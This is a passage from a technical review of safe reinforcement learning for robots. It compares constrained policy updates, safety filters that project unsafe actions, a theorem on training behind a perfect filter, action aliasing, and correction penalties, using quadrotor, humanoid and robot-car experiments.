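In the earlier example, the cost is 1.5 and the limit is zero. The reward step is (0.6, 0.8) and the cost-reducing step is (−1, 0). To lower the cost by 0.75, μ must be about 0.84, which makes the mixture (−0.75, 0.125). This mixture lowers predicted reward by 0.35, compared with 0.6 for the cost-reducing step alone. Kanwar and colleagues' guarantee of an increase in reward does not apply here, because it requires a cost-reducing step that does not itself reduce reward. The best step with the same cost reduction would be (−0.75, 0.66), which raises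 predicted reward slightly. Kanwar and colleagues use the mixture because solving for the best step is often numerically unstable in large networks.

They ran each method for 20 million steps, five times per task. The table gives the share of episodes without any violation, followed by the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
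| Point robot, reach goals | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 81%, −1.3 | 15%, 0.95 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 47%, 0.9 | 76%, −2.4 | 76%, −1.6 | 3%, 0.08 |
| Car, drive in a circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 89%, 11 | 75%, 7.1 |
| Hopper, keep to a speed limit | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 72%, 460 | 72%, 1,000 |

In the first two tasks, CPO and PCPO were safer but earned negative returns, which suggests that the robots hardly attempted the tasks. SB-TRPO made progress on both, but still committed violations in about a third of episodes in one and half in the other. Kanwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety on the hardest tasks. On Hopper, it did no better than CPO.

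They also found that adding a critic, which the other methods use, raised the return in the button task from 1.9 to 5.0 but also raised the cost from 15 to 36. They attribute this to violations being too rare for a cost critic to learn much from, while the reward critic learns well, so the updates favour reward. Changing the safety bias between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward against safety almost linearly, so a designer still has to choose how much reward to give up.

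### Testing new weights before accepting them

The update methods described so far evaluate a new policy using only episodes that the old policy produced. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) test the new policy itself before accepting it. Their method, SCPO, adds the output of a neural network to that of a cautious controller that engineers already trust. The network's output is zero at first, so training starts from the trusted controller's safe policy.

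Let v(θ) measure how far the policy with weights θ exceeds a safety limit in simulated runs, with negative values meaning that it is safe. SCPO looks for the change Δ closest to the ordinary training step that satisfies

$$v(\theta)+\nabla v(\theta)^\top\Delta+\tfrac{\ell}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\le 0$$

The last term allows for curvature, and ℓ is an upper bound on the curvature of v. In the original example, with ℓ = 1, SCPO shrinks the reward step (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.06, 0.53), while PCPO changes it to (0.2, 0.8). Allowing for curvature therefore slows SCPO's progress.

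SCPO stores recent changes to the weights with their measured effects on safety and searches only among combinations of these changes, so it does not need the gradient of v. The size of the problem then depends on the number of stored changes, not the size of the network. SCPO also measures the safety of the new weights before accepting them. If they fail, it raises ℓ and tries again. If the first policy is safe, every later one is safe in the scenarios that the measurement covers.

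In one experiment, a network learned to control a point with a position and a velocity by imitating an aggressive, noisy expert that could not stabilise the point from some starting states. The learned policy came to behave more like the expert but stayed stable wherever the trusted controller was stable. Cao and colleagues checked this on a grid of 50 by 50 states, but a grid check would be impossible for a robot with dozens of state variables. SCPO measures the safety of each training step before correcting it, so a designer would want to run these tests in simulation.

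Anisimov and colleagues replace repeated testing with a proof that covers a whole region of weights. They consider an agent that is already safe on one task and must learn another while staying safe on the first. An engineer supplies a rule that identifies unsafe actions in the first task, such as stepping towards a hole in the ice. Their method, SafeAdapt, lists every state with at least one unsafe action and looks for the largest box around the current weights in which every policy prefers a safe action in all those states.

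To prove this, SafeAdapt passes ranges of weights through the network and calculates a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M/(M + 1) is enough. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, for example, a total above 0.75 means the safe actions average more than 0.25 each and the unsafe one has less than 0.25, so the most likely action is safe. Training on the new task can use any gradient method, as long as it moves weights that leave the box back to its edge after each update.

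The experiments used small grid tasks, with ten runs each. In *Frozen Lake*, the agent must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, which moved between the first task and the second. After learning the second task, an agent trained without restrictions safely completed only 10 per cent of episodes on the first. A method that penalises changes to important weights reached 60 per cent, and SafeAdapt reached 100 per cent. All three agents always reached the goal in the second task. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt performed slightly worse than the others on the second task. The box is not guaranteed to contain a good policy for a new task.

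Unlike the bounds for PCPO and CPO, which cover only an average, this guarantee covers every dangerous state. But it requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its most likely action, which an exploring agent does not do. It also applies only to the first task, so the agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns the second.

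## Whether the correction loses reward

Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and every action above 0.7 is unsafe. The reward policy, trained without a filter, proposes 0.9, which would earn 10. The filter replaces it with the nearest safe action, 0.7, which earns 1. The best safe action, 0.2, would earn 5. Of the 9 points lost, 5 are unavoidable under the safety limit, and the other 4 are lost because the nearest safe action is not the best one.

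Training the policy with the filter in the loop can recover those 4 points. Every proposal above 0.7 now earns 1, and a proposal of 0.2 earns 5, so 0.2 is the best proposal. A learner that changes its proposals in small steps may still get stuck at 0.9, because all nearby proposals earn the same reward. A more cautious filter can prevent the recovery entirely. If it permits only actions between 0.4 and 0.7, and none of those earns more than 1, the policy cannot earn 5 however long it trains.

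Researchers disagree about whether filtering reduces reward partly because they consider different procedures. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that if a learned critic picks the best action and a filter projects it, the result is optimal when the action was already safe but generally not otherwise. Oh and colleagues cite that paper as an example of the common view that filters limit performance, and they prove that a filter need not reduce reward in the long run. The two results are compatible because Gros and colleagues consider a policy trained without regard to the filter, while Oh and colleagues keep the filter in place throughout training.

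### Filtering a frozen policy

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared the two procedures on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Their filter plans 20 steps ahead to check that a safe continuation exists. They set the position limits 5 per cent tighter than the figure, so a drone that followed the figure perfectly would break the limits. They trained five policies for each setting and tested them from 100 safe starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

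An ordinary policy averaged a reward of 222 without the filter and 200 with it. Policies trained with the filter averaged 214 with it and broke no limits in the tests, so at least 14 of the 22 points the ordinary policy lost were avoidable.

A much simpler change recovered most of this reward. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without a filter but subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each violation, the filtered policy averaged 210. The remaining gap of 4 points is small next to standard deviations of about 14. On a real quadrotor, where the maximum reward was 375, the ordinary policy averaged 264 with the filter, the best penalised one 312 and the best filter-trained one 316. The filter-trained policies had two other advantages: they were penalised for each correction, and their training episodes always began in a state from which the filter could guarantee safety.

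The policy trained with the filter came to depend on it. With a correction penalty of 1, the policy's return fell from 214 to 31 when the researchers removed the filter. An engineer who trains a policy this way has to deploy the filter too.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained the reward policy of FAITH without its filter and added the filter afterwards. In a task where a car drives in a circle, the average return was 9.0, against 19.2 for the full method. In the task with a point on a line, it was −230 instead of −221, where the best possible return is −219. The share of safe episodes also fell by about two percentage points in each task. They suggest that a policy that has not adapted to the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, which fill the stored data and make a good filter harder to learn.

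It would help to know in advance how much a given policy will lose. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, offer a bound:

$$J_r(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi)-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\bar\delta}$$

Here π is the original policy, π̃ is the filtered one, and δ̄ is the largest KL divergence between their action probabilities in any state. A_max is the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with following π. Like the bounds for PCPO, this bound is too loose to be of much use. With a discount factor of 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 and an A_max of only 0.1, it allows a loss of 140, although the discounted return cannot exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound also requires a finite divergence, and the divergence is infinite if the original policy draws its actions from a continuous distribution and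 the filter returns one definite action.

### Repeated overrides and chattering

A frozen policy does not learn from the filter's corrections, so it proposes the blocked action again at the next step, and the filter overrides it again. Sometimes the machine comes to a standstill, like the robots that braked in front of an obstacle in the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues. In other cases it chatters, oscillating as the policy pushes towards the limit and the filter pushes back.

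Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, observed this on a real humanoid robot. Its policy was a tracker, trained to make the joints follow a prescribed motion. In the test, the motion took one hand through the space around a basketball. The filter held the hand short of its prescribed position, so the tracker pushed it forward again. With a tracker called TWIST2, operators had to stop five of ten trials because the robot thrashed violently. TWIST2 completed all ten after further training with the filter running, during which it received observations of the nearest constraint and was penalised when the filter corrected it. Another tracker, SONIC, completed all ten without this training, so the severity depends on the policy as well as the filter.

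Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how fast the control inputs change between steps, a metric from *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023). In simulation, the ordinary policy scored 16.4 and the best filter-trained policy 7.5. They subtracted the squared size of each correction, times a weight, from the reward. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 cut the chattering score to 3.0 but also cut the return from 214 to 202. Penalising corrections therefore means choosing a weight again, although the filter still enforces the limits if the weight is wrong.

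When a filter replaces an action, switching abruptly to a safety-only policy makes a robot jitter, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026). The paper's filter instead samples up to 200 candidate actions and, from those that pass the safety check, executes the one closest to the proposed action.

Training with the filter may not help much if the policy cannot observe what the filter is reacting to. Suppose the ball is slightly to the left of the hand's path in one scene and slightly to the right in another. A tracker that receives no information about obstacles chooses the same action in both, although it should move the hand in opposite directions. Mohnot and colleagues measured the effect in simulated household scenes, with a filter that could relax its constraints when it could not satisfy them all:

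| Further training of TWIST2 | Time in violation | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 3.8 cm |
| With the filter and constraint observations | 5.0% | 3.5 cm |
| With the filter, observations and penalties | 1.7% | 4.3 cm |

Letting the policy observe the nearest constraint reduced both violations and tracking error, without any change to the reward. The penalties reduced violations further but made tracking worse. For SONIC, training with the filter cut the time in violation from 20 to 14 per cent but raised the tracking error from 7 to 13 cm. Mohnot and colleagues suspect this happened because SONIC receives no feedback about its position in the room.

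### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. It therefore intervenes only if the proposed action could take the system out of the largest safe set. Their theorem, which Oh and colleagues published in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026, assumes that

- a perfect filter exists,
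- every training episode starts in the safe set,
- the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and
- the rewards are bounded.

The sets of states and actions must also meet some technical conditions. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter in place. If a policy comes within ε of the best return achievable in the filtered environment, running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

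The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action a, and the environment executes φ(s, a), the filter's output. The executed actions are always safe, so the agent cannot get a higher return than the best safe policy. It can match that policy's return by proposing the same actions, which the filter leaves unchanged.

Oh and colleagues express this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. For any estimate V of future value,

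$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s')\big]\;=\;\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s')\big]$$

where sup denotes the best achievable value, 𝒜 is the set of all actions, 𝒜_safe(s) is the safe action set, and s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The two sides are equal because, as a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. With discounting, the Bellman equation has only one solution, so the filtered problem and the safe problem assign the same value to every state in the safe set.

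The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. In the opening example, 0.2 would still be the best proposal if the filter turned 0.9 into 0 instead of 0.7. The choice of substitute matters a great deal for a frozen policy and may affect how fast a policy learns, but it doesn't change the best return that training can reach.

Oh and colleagues describe the policy as agnostic to the filter, meaning that it needs no description of the filter and no safety term in its reward. The filter still affects the policy throughout training, and the policy needs the same filter at deployment. It also has to choose its actions from the full state. The humanoid trackers that could not observe obstacles did not meet this requirement.

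The theorem is asymptotic, so it identifies the best policy in the filtered environment but not how long an algorithm takes to find it. The convergence results that carry over apply to methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, and require enough exploration with the filter in place. The theorem also covers only per-state limits, not limits on total cost.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the filter be perfect. If a filter forbids some safe actions but always returns a permitted action and leaves permitted ones unchanged, the same proof shows that the best return is that of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. In the long run, any needless loss comes from the safe actions that the filter forbids. When α is small, for example, the car's barrier filter requires braking where even full acceleration is safe.

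Zhang and colleagues measured the price of such caution on a simulated humanoid that had to walk at a commanded velocity and keep out of protected areas. They took a walking policy trained without a filter and corrected its velocity command with a barrier filter at several values of α:

| Controller | Safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
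| Barrier filter, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.7% | 2,362 |
| Barrier filter, α = 5 | 94.8% | 2,373 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |

At its most cautious setting, the barrier filter lost 14 per cent of the unfiltered return. FAITH was just as safe and lost only 3 per cent. Part of the difference may come from training, since only FAITH's policy was trained with its filter.

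### Testing the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a two-wheeled robot car. In Goal, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle and had to avoid crossing the wall. They trained SAC with each of two filters, one using a rollout-based monitor and the other a value-based one. For comparison, they trained unfiltered SAC, with episodes ending at any violation, and CPO, which limits expected cost. They ran each method five times per task, with 100,000 training steps per run in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

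The rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

On Goal, the two filtered agents earned nearly identical returns, at least as high as unfiltered SAC's. CPO's return was much lower at 100,000 steps but matched the others' when Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than all the others. CPO earned almost nothing within the 150,000 steps, but after it converged, its return was about the same as that of unfiltered SAC and the agent with the value-based filter.

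CPO converges later than SAC because it learns only from recent data, while SAC reuses old data. CPO's poor return within the step limit is therefore weak evidence about the best policy it can find. The filtered agent's higher return on Circle probably reflects better learning too, since unfiltered SAC could in principle find the same safe policy but most likely settled on a worse one. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by keeping the agent from wasting experience on crashes, since driving fast around the circle often leads into the wall.

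The violation counts don't account for the training and tuning needed to build the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy and its safety value for two million simulated steps before the reward policy started, 20 times the number of steps allowed on Goal. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations.

None of this tests the theorem's central claim directly, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. The best safe return is known for the point on a line, a problem with only two state variables, where it is −219.37. An agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on that problem with an exact barrier filter averaged −219.40, which is very close to what the theorem predicts.

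### When the nearest action is not the best

Retraining is not always possible, and a filter that has to correct a frozen policy should choose its substitute well. Suppose an action has two components and its value is

$$Q(a)=-10\,(a_1-1)^2-(a_2-1)^2$$

The best action is (1, 1), with a value of 0, but safety requires a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. The nearest safe action is (0.5, 0.5), with a value of −2.75. Projecting to this action changes both components equally, although a change to the first lowers the value ten times as much as the same change to the second. A projection that weights squared changes to the first component ten times as heavily returns about (0.91, 0.09), which has a value of about −0.91 and is the best safe action in this example.

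Gros and colleagues propose a more general remedy of dropping the projection and picking the safe action with the highest critic value. In the opening example, this would select 0.2 immediately. However, the output of a neural-network critic can rise and fall many times across the safe set, so finding its maximum at every step may be slow.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep the projection but take its weights from the critic. They measure how sharply the value curves downwards around the proposed action in each direction, and use the result as the weight matrix:

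$$W(s)=-\nabla_a^2\,Q(s,\mu(s)),\qquad a_W=\arg\min_{a\ \text{safe}}\ (a-\mu(s))^\top W(s)\,(a-\mu(s))$$

Here μ(s) is the proposed action, which is assumed to be the action with the highest critic value. In the example, W has 20 and 2 on its diagonal, which gives the ten-to-one weighting. The safety constraints don't change, so the filter is as safe as before.

If the value is exactly quadratic in the action, the weighted projection finds the safe action that the critic rates highest. Otherwise, its value falls short of that action's by at most

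$$\frac{L\,D^3}{3\mu^3}$$

where L limits how fast the curvature changes from one action to another, μ² is the smallest curvature in any direction (this μ is a number, not the policy), and D is the largest weighted distance from the proposal to any of the actions compared. Lin and Xu prove that the weighted projection beats the ordinary one if the gain predicted by the quadratic approximation is at least as large as this bound. In the example, the predicted gain is 2.75 − 0.91 = 1.84. With μ² = 2 and D = 2.35, the bound is about 1.5 if L is 1, so the weighted projection is certain to be better. If L is 1.3, the bound is about 2.0 and the guarantee no longer applies, though the weighted projection may still be better.

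A learned critic adds another error that grows with the square root of the error in its curvature. Lin and Xu therefore train the critic to keep its curvature strong and steady. They tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor following a path past obstacles. Compared with ordinary projection, the filter kept the quadrotor closer to the path near obstacles, lost less value and took about as long to compute. They show this in charts for a single task and do not report average returns.

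The method cannot recover the reward lost in the opening example. The action there has only one component, so every positive weight gives the same nearest action, 0.7. The method also requires the value to curve downwards everywhere in the relevant region, but in the example the value falls from 10 to 1 and then rises to 5.

A more general problem is that the critic may not account for later corrections. Suppose one safe action leads towards a reward of 10 that the filter will later block, leaving the agent with 1, and another leads to a reward of 5. A critic trained without the filter rates the first action higher. Gros and colleagues avoid this by restricting the critic's training to safe actions at every step. Lin and Xu's training target instead uses the best of all actions at the next step, including unsafe ones. Their result that the filter can find the long-term optimum therefore holds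 only if the critic already accounts for the filter. The filter in *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems via Approximate HJB* (2026) has the same limitation, because it minimises a cost estimate from the problem without safety constraints.

In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) account for later corrections but not for reward. Making the smallest correction at each step does not necessarily minimise the total, because a small early correction can avoid a large one later. They trained a network to estimate how much correction a fixed controller will still need from each state if the filter acts as well as possible. Their filter penalises an action if its correction now, plus the network's estimate for the next state, exceeds the estimate for the current state. The safety constraint stays strict, so errors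 in the network cannot make the filter unsafe.

They tested it on a simulated drone that had to fly past two spheres. In one run, the first proposal was safe, so an ordinary barrier filter let it through. By the network's estimate, this raised the total correction needed by about 2. The new filter changed the proposal, which added 0.72 to the total but lowered the estimate of later corrections by 0.70. Over 100 starting points, it reduced the average total squared correction from 200 to 101, and the drone reached its goal safely every time. The filter based on the unconstrained cost estimate reduced the total only to 189, but it is meant to lower the task's cost rather than the amount of correction.

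A smaller total correction preserves reward only if the original proposals were good. The network is specific to one controller, so it would become outdated if the policy kept learning. The filter changes some safe proposals, so it is not perfect in the sense of Oh and colleagues, and their theorem does not cover it.

Sometimes no action close to the proposed one helps with the task. Jun and Joa simulated a car that could park in any of four places, with a separately trained policy proposing a route to each. In 50 of their 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the initially preferred side of the car park. In all 50, a filter that tracked only the highest-ranked route stopped safely at the wall without reaching a parking place. Their own filter searches for a safe path that is likely under all four proposals taken together, so it can switch to another route. With the same two-second look-ahead, it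 reached a parking place in 99 of the 100 scenarios.

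## Whether the policy can learn through the correction

Oh and colleagues proved that a policy trained with a perfect filter can match the best safe policy, but the learning algorithm still has to find that policy. This is hard for a gradient-based algorithm if all nearby proposals earn the same reward, as in the earlier example of a proposal stuck at 0.9.

### Two places for the projection

An engineer can treat the projection as part of the environment, as the proof by Oh and colleagues does, and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Alternatively, the projection can be the last layer of the policy, as in *SAFTER* (2026). The policy then outputs the executed action, and training differentiates through the projection to compute how changing the weights would change that action.

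For a policy that outputs a single action μ_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's weights and φ for the filter, the two gradients are

$$\text{environment:}\quad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q_{\text{prop}}(s,a)\big],\qquad a=\mu_\theta(s)$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\;M(s)\;\nabla_a Q_{\text{exec}}(s,a)\big],\qquad a=\phi(s,\mu_\theta(s))$$

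The critic Q_prop scores proposals, and the critic Q_exec scores executed actions. M is the Jacobian of the projection, which gives the rate at which each component of the executed action changes with each component of the proposal. If both critics were exact, the two gradients would be identical, because a proposal has the same value as the action that replaces it. In practice the critics are learned, and their errors affect the two gradients differently.

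### Action aliasing

Suppose an action has two components and the first must not exceed 0.5. Projection turns both (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.2), so both proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Suppose also that the best action is (0.3, 0.2), which is safe, and that the value of an executed action is

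$$Q_{\text{exec}}(a)=-(a_1-0.3)^2-(a_2-0.2)^2$$

When the projection is part of the environment, the critic learns the same value, −0.04, for every proposal (a₁, 0.2) with a₁ above 0.5. Its gradient with respect to a₁ is zero there, so it gives the policy no signal to lower a₁ from 0.9 towards 0.3.

With the projection in the policy, the critic isn't flat. At the executed action (0.5, 0.2) its gradient is (−0.4, 0), which correctly points towards a smaller first component. But the gradient then passes through the Jacobian, which here is

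$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The product is (0, 0), so the policy again does not change. A matrix like this is rank-deficient, meaning that some changes to its input have no effect on its output. The policy can still learn the second component. From a proposal of (0.9, 0.6), the gradient after multiplication by the Jacobian is (0, −0.8), which moves the second component towards 0.2 and leaves the first at 0.9. Where two limits meet at a corner, M is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state.

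Updates for other states may still help, because all states share the network's weights and a change made for one can shift the proposal in another. Random exploration helps too. Suppose the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the first component. With a mean of 0.6, about 16 per cent of its proposals fall below 0.5, where smaller values earn more, so the algorithm can detect the improvement. With a mean of 0.9, only about 3 in 100,000 fall below 0.5.

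Aliasing is worse when a filter replaces unsafe actions instead of projecting them. An emergency stop turns every unsafe proposal into the same action, so the surface is flat in all directions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) gives this as a reason to blend the policy smoothly with its safe alternative instead of switching abruptly between them.

### Which action should receive the credit

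Gros and colleagues derived the Jacobian, M, in 2020. They showed that leaving it out generally biases the gradient, and recommended including it. For limits that are linear in the action, M = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary. In the example, N has the single column (0, 1).

The bias is not always harmful. In the example, leaving out M would apply (−0.4, 0) to the proposal and eventually bring it inside the limit, where it could reach 0.3. But if the best action were at 0.8, leaving out M would keep pushing the proposal further past the limit for no gain, and the shared weights could cause similar drift in other states.

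Policies that draw their actions at random raise a different problem. Their usual gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. That requires a probability for each action. With a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, projection moves 84 per cent of the samples to exactly 0.5, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues proved that the gradient is still unbiased if the algorithm uses the probability of the original proposal and the advantage of the executed action:

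$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat a\mid s)\;A(s,\phi(s,\hat a))\big]$$

Here â is the proposal before projection. Gros and colleagues illustrated this on one small simulated system, without comparing it to the alternatives.

*OptLayer* had already compared several alternatives in experiments. A simulated arm with six joints had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, itself or its surroundings. The filter enforced 36 limits on the joints and 20 on collisions. The learning algorithm was TRPO, which ran for 7,000 episodes with each of four update rules:

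| Executed action | Action that the update credits | Episodes to an average reward of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Proposal | 5,350 |
| Corrected | Proposal | 4,950 |
| Corrected | Corrected | Not reached |
| Corrected | Proposal, with a penalty for violating the limits, then corrected action with its full reward | 3,250 |

The arm never properly learned to avoid collisions under the first rule, which uses no filter, but it avoided them completely under the other three, which all use one. The second rule matches the formula of Gros and colleagues. The third rule, which credits the corrected actions, failed, probably because those actions were at first too far from anything the policy would have chosen, and TRPO assumes that its data come from the current policy. The fourth rule also credits corrected actions, but only after an update that discourages proposals far outside the limits.

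A policy trained with the fourth rule then controlled a real arm, which reached round a balloon that the unfiltered policy had knocked down. In a simpler task with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle, the real arm learned from scratch for six hours without ever touching the cake.

### Comparing the two placements

Markgraf and colleagues proved that both placements have the same best achievable return if the safe action set is convex, so that each proposal has only one nearest safe action. Some algorithms, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), also make identical updates at every step under both placements if they start from the same weights. A2C samples its actions at random, and its critic estimates only the value of each state. Its updates don't depend on how the value changes with the action, so neither the flat surface nor the Jacobian affects them.

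They differ for TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and follows the slope of an action critic. Markgraf and colleagues tested both algorithms on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum,
- balancing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane,
- steering a point to a goal past three obstacles, and
- running a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms near a set temperature.

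They trained each version seven times and tested every trained policy from ten random starts.

Without further changes, TD3 did about equally well with either placement on the pendulum. On the other three tasks it did clearly worse with the projection in the policy, where several training runs failed to converge, while none failed with the projection in the environment. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the critics' errors. A perfect critic would have a flat surface, but a neural network usually leaves some slope, which may happen to point the right way. With the projection in the policy, the Jacobian removes that component of the gradient however accurate the critic is.

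### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy in the environment placement is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

$$r(s,\phi(s,a))-w\,\|a-\phi(s,a)\|^2$$

In the example, with w = 1, the penalty is now 0.16 for a proposal of 0.9 and 0.01 for one of 0.6, so the critic's value estimate rises as the proposal approaches the limit.

A reward penalty can't fix the Jacobian, so researchers who put the projection in the policy usually add the same squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a loss of this kind to move the policy towards its filtered actions. The distance is zero at the boundary, so the loss moves a proposal of 0.9 towards 0.5 but not on to 0.3. It also doesn't account for later corrections that the action may cause.

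Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead. This second critic scores proposals and predicts the discounted sum of all future penalties, which the policy then tries to reduce:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\big(M(s)\,\nabla_a Q_{\text{exec}}-\nabla_a Q_{\text{pen}}\big)\big]$$

If actions near the boundary tend to lead to more interventions later, the predicted penalty keeps falling as the proposed action moves inside the boundary. A smooth network also smooths the corner where the immediate penalty ends, which probably helps move the proposed action across the boundary.

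Markgraf and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives TD3's average return with the best weight for each remedy, and returns closer to zero are better:

| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
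| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Both remedies improved the policy placement on every task and reduced its convergence failures. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the environment placement with a penalty. But the standard deviations were mostly between 5 and 20 points, and picking the best of four weights afterwards inflates the results for all the remedies. The published figures for the distance loss on the building task are also the same for TD3 and A2C at every weight, so one set is probably a copying error.

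Which remedy works better depends on where the best safe action lies. In the balancing tasks, the upright position is both safe and rewarding, so the best action is often well inside the limits. The policy can reach it with the penalty critic, while the distance loss tends to leave the policy at the edge. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. The shortest safe route passes close to it, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary. The distance loss moves the policy towards that action, while the penalty critic may steer the point further from the obstacle than necessary. In the building task, comfort and cost compete, and the penalty critic did slightly better.

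In principle, a reward penalty does not reduce the return an agent can achieve, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. During training, however, an agent that explores near a boundary keeps crossing it by accident and incurring the penalty, so it may learn to stay too far away. On the pendulum, a penalty weight of 2 eliminated interventions for TD3 in the environment placement but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

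The penalty affected A2C even more strongly. On the pendulum, A2C's return was −177 without a penalty and −25 with a weight of 0.5, but −156 with a weight of 2. In the navigation task, every weight reduced its return. At weights of 1 and 2, interventions rose from 57 per episode to 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the problems on this task to the difficulty of balancing safety against progress.

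### Training a quadrotor behind a filter

Despite these difficulties, training was much faster with the filter in the quadrotor experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. The experiments used PPO with the correction penalties and safe starting states described earlier, and credited the original proposal.

With both filtering and safe starts, agents reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times faster than with ordinary training, and passed a return of 200 out of 250 in 2.5 times fewer steps. Part of the gain came from the starts alone, since an agent learns little from an episode that begins with an unavoidable violation. The filter cut the share of training steps that broke a limit from 83 per cent to 0.22 per cent. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed a limit slightly when it could not otherwise find a solution. CPO and the safety layer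 of Dalal and colleagues did not converge on these tasks.

The controllers for the real quadrotor learned in a simulator with added noise and random variations, where the filter reduced training violations from 48 per cent of steps to 6 per cent. In flight, the best filter-trained policy had only a slightly higher return than the policy trained with a simple penalty for violations, and it chattered more (a score of 200 against 144). Raising the correction penalty tenfold lowered its chattering score to 154 but also lowered its return from 316 to 306.

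### Taking the filter away

The filter stayed on during those flights. A policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it, and aliasing is one reason. If proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 always earned the same reward as 0.5, training did not push the policy towards 0.5. The training data also never showed what happens when the robot carries out an action of 0.9. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the formal point that the safety guarantee covers the filtered action, not the policy on its own.

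In the simulated flights of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the loss of return without the filter depended on the correction penalty:

| Weight on corrections during training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a large enough penalty, the policy learned to fly without the filter, and penalty weights up to 10 reduced its return little or not at all. Violations became rarer as the weight rose, but every policy still broke the limits without the filter.

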